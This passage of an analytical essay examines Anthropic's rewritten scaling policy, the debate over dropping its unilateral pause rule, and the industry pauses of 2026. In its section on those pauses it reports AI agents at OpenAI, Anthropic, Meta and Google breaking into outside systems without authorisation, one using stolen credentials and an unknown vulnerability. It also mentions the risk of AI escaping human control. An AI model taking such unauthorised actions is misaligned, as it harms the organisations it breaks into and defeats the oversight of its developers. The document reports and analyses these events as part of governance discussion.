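Anthropic then made three smaller revisions by the end of May. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that the company assesses its own work, though the trust may choose not to use the power. The May revision changed the definition of CB-2.

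### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He says he never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thinks a demanding target helps only if people believe they can reach it. Resistance to jailbreaks was demanding but seemed achievable, and many teams worked on it. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and staff understood that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would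 be much the same. Staff could gamble on long-shot projects, or improve security bit by bit and hope the threshold was further away than it looked, but they no longer felt the urgency that had driven the work on jailbreaks.

The rule also affected how the company judged its own models. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky thinks the public would have gained little. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision. But when tests are ambiguous, such pressure could easily decide the result even if everyone is honest.

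He also doubts that a lone pause would have worked as a warning. Anthropic could not have proved that its model was dangerous, so he expects it would have looked alarmist, and companies close behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that pausing alone may be right in some future situation, but he doesn't think anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to make a promise about it.

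Anthropic revised the old rule early instead of keeping it until it had to use the escape clause. Karnofsky argues that keeping it would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and that abandoning it at the last moment would have sent a worse message to other companies.

### The critics' case

Many people in the AI safety community had understood the pause rule as unconditional. One critic reports more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described it as binding, often in response to complaints that the company was pushing the technology forward. Others say people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky concedes that the policy easily gave the impression that the rule was unconditional and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, though he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

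The critics have the stronger argument. The policy's opening summary stated the promise without any exception, and the exception for careless rivals was in a footnote. Karnofsky was clearer in his Carnegie Endowment primer, which discusses escape clauses openly, but most people who relied on the promise heard about it from the company.

A more fundamental objection is that Anthropic gave up its pause rule in exactly the case for which people had wanted it. A company that can build the safeguards in time doesn't have to pause, so the rule limits the risk only if the safeguards turn out to be infeasible. Karnofsky's main reason for dropping the rule was that the next level of safeguards was infeasible. Critics add that if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it no longer thinks the promise is wise, outsiders are relying on the company's judgement, and that if the policy had stated this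 from the beginning, it would have attracted less trust.

Around 2023, many people who worried about AI chose to develop tests and conditional commitments instead of campaigning for direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Some critics now think this was a mistake. Karnofsky answers that politicians showed even less interest in slowing AI down immediately, so the failure of conditional commitments is no argument for having campaigned for direct limits. Neither side can show what such a campaign would have achieved with the same people and money.

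Critics were also frustrated that Anthropic treated the lack of political support as fixed, when its own public statements help to shape it. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it was in February. The company has since moved in that direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing for several dangers, including biological weapons. In the essay proposing this, he wrote that the measures Anthropic had mostly supported until then, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough".

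Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the rule and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and said why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise nobody will follow. They still expect drawbacks. A company that broke a pause promise would have faced intense scrutiny, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would draw nearly as much. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without the reports.

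They suggest promises that Anthropic could have made on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. Karnofsky's objection doesn't apply to these promises, because Anthropic could clearly keep them and would have no reason to misjudge a model to escape them. They wouldn't replace a pause, but it is hard to see why Anthropic left them out.

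### Whether a lone pause would lower the risk

Both sides make claims about what would happen if one company stopped and the others didn't. For weapons, an example with made-up numbers shows what the outcome depends on.

Suppose the leading company has a new model that would cause 0.02 additional attacks a month. In four months, a rival will release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers will then use the rival's model, and the rate will be 0.05 a month whatever the leader does. Holding the leader's model back for six months would therefore prevent 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 attacks, and holding it back for a year would prevent the same number.

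The pause might also help the rival release its model sooner, for instance if customers and investors move to the rival. Each month the rival gains this way adds 0.05 attacks. A gain of one month reduces the benefit of the pause from 0.08 attacks prevented to 0.03, and a gain of two months means the pause adds 0.02 attacks overall. The pause breaks even if the rival gains 1.6 months (0.08 ÷ 0.05).

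On the other hand, a pause might persuade lawmakers to act. A law that raised the rival's safeguards to the leader's standard for a year would cut the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 attacks a month, preventing 0.36 attacks. If a pause had a 10% chance of leading to that law, it would prevent 0.036 attacks on average, which would offset most of the harm from speeding up the rival by one month. Karnofsky would put the chance well below 10%, and his critics would probably put it higher, so much of their dispute is about politics.

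A four-month lead is realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

So Karnofsky is probably right that a pause of several years by one company would do little about this risk. That is a reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but the leading company could still commit to withholding a model with inadequate safeguards until a rival releases an equally capable one. Such a pause would last only a few months, and it would apply when stopping alone does the most good. Version 3.0 retains a little of this idea, because its commitments are more demanding when Anthropic has a clear lead.

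The example leaves out theft, which gives a company another reason to delay training. It also leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. Many of the critics worry about this more than about weapons, and the numbers for it could be quite different.

### How the new policy has worked so far

Events since February partly test Karnofsky's claim that goals can drive work without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set a goal that month to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company was only moderately confident of doing this by the target date of 1 January 2027. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared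 the goal complete on 6 October.

Anthropic met its goal nearly three months early, on a problem that bears directly on AI-assisted weapons development. This supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal backed by a company's leadership can be enough. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, which makes a deadline easier to meet. A goal that conflicts with a product launch will be a harder test.

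Karnofsky also expected people to find it easier to be honest about risk once the answer had less severe consequences. CB-2 is the obvious place to check this, because the policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause if a model reaches that threshold and the company can't protect it against states. Yet Anthropic's assessments from June to September all concluded that its best models had not reached CB-2. If the pause rule had been the only thing preventing a different conclusion, we might have expected one by now.

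This is weak evidence, because the models may lack the capability, and outside reviewers mostly agreed that they do. But a company has other reasons to avoid announcing that its product could help someone make a novel weapon, since customers, regulators and investors would react. Removing the pause rule therefore reduces the pressure on the people who make these judgements but doesn't eliminate it.

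### The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

The first notable pauses came only after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and they had little to do with weapons. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that led up to them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later reported similar break-ins during tests of their models.

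OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents acted without authorisation. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites. Over the following months, the companies held back several other things.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some training | Its agents had acted without authorisation |
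| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Some training | Its agents had acted without authorisation |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Full access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra | The model reached the Critical level for cyber risk |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |
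| November 2026 | Anthropic | The general release of some leading models | Safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough |

None of the training pauses was a response to a chemical or biological weapons threshold. The GPT-6 Astra decision is the clearest case of a capability threshold leading to a restriction, and it concerned hacking. OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber risk rating and limited who could use the features that made it dangerous, instead of withholding the whole model.

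The last row comes closest to a pause over weapons. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has put off the general release of some models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Misuse includes helping someone make a weapon, but it also includes helping someone hack a bank, and Anthropic did not link the decision to either of its weapons thresholds. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* emphasises hacking. The company also hasn't stopped releasing models altogether. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it has continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months.

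The weapons thresholds still had some effect. When Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, it didn't need to stop anything, because the filters it had built for that threshold had been running for more than a year. This is how a conditional commitment should work if the company starts building safeguards early enough. The danger also affected who could use the models. The general public can't use Mythos, and OpenAI released its biology model only to approved organisations.

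The summer's training pauses followed actual incidents, whereas a capability threshold depends on tests that experts can dispute. Once an AI system has broken into another company, its ability to do so is no longer in dispute. The evidence is public, the victim wants an explanation, and staff who want to slow down don't first have to win a debate about probabilities. There is no comparable warning for biological weapons, because the incident that proved the capability would itself be an attack.

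### Proposals to pace the whole industry

In September Amodei proposed that companies and governments deliberately control the speed of AI development. Under the plan, summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

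Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others and has begun working with them. OpenAI made the same commitment and started a pilot in November. Several leading companies promised to police themselves in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged similar steps across the industry. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

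An evaluator inside the company could help with several of the problems that weakened the old pause rule. They could see whether staff were under pressure to misjudge a model, or whether a security standard had quietly become easier to meet. How much they see depends on how fully the company gives them the access it promised. thezvi welcomes the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks the companies haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they offered because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

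In the November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, he wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, rules on the pace of development, and limits on how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. BusinessToday reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that failed the safety requirements. The power to stop a model would restore something close to the old pause rule, except that it would apply to every company and regulators would enforce it.

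If every company held its models back for six months, all the attacks that follow from them would start six months later. Using the earlier numbers, that would prevent 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 attacks, nearly four times the 0.08 that the leader could prevent by stopping alone. No rival would gain from the delay unless it was in a country that hadn't joined.

thezvi supports most of these proposals but wonders who will make them effective. A careless company could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements and reveals very little, and the large developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes nothing unless someone can act on the results. This is a fair criticism of the proposals for reports and tests. It applies less to a waiting period, because a regulator can count the days without having to judge anyone's reasoning, though it would still have to establish when a company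 began using the model.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, though smaller research projects continue, and it is testing a 14-day waiting period. According to BusinessToday, it is also moving well over a hundred people into work on security, alignment and monitoring. It has set up restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

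The reason for the delay resembles a conditional commitment. Amodei says the company waited because it decided that training the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had, and that no incident prompted the decision. But Anthropic chose this standard when the model was almost due, and it will judge for itself whether it has met it. Under the old kind of promise, the company would have had to publish the standard years earlier, before it knew how inconvenient it would be. It might then have chosen one that was impossible to meet, as Karnofsky thinks it did in 2023. Waiting to set a standard lets a company learn more about what is feasible, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

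The delay also bears on Karnofsky's February prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Strictly speaking, he may still be right, since the policy allowed the delay but didn't require it. But six weeks is substantial when rivals are only a few months behind, and the delay did less commercial damage than one might have feared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day on the stock market isn't much evidence, and Amodei himself calls the delays costly. Still, after a summer of break-ins, investors don't seem to have seen a short pause as a sign of weakness.

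Amodei continues to reject a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes safe development is possible nor how the company would notice that it was wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

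Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has also set itself a deadline that month for deciding whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training the next model. Amodei has said he may extend the delay in training if they haven't.
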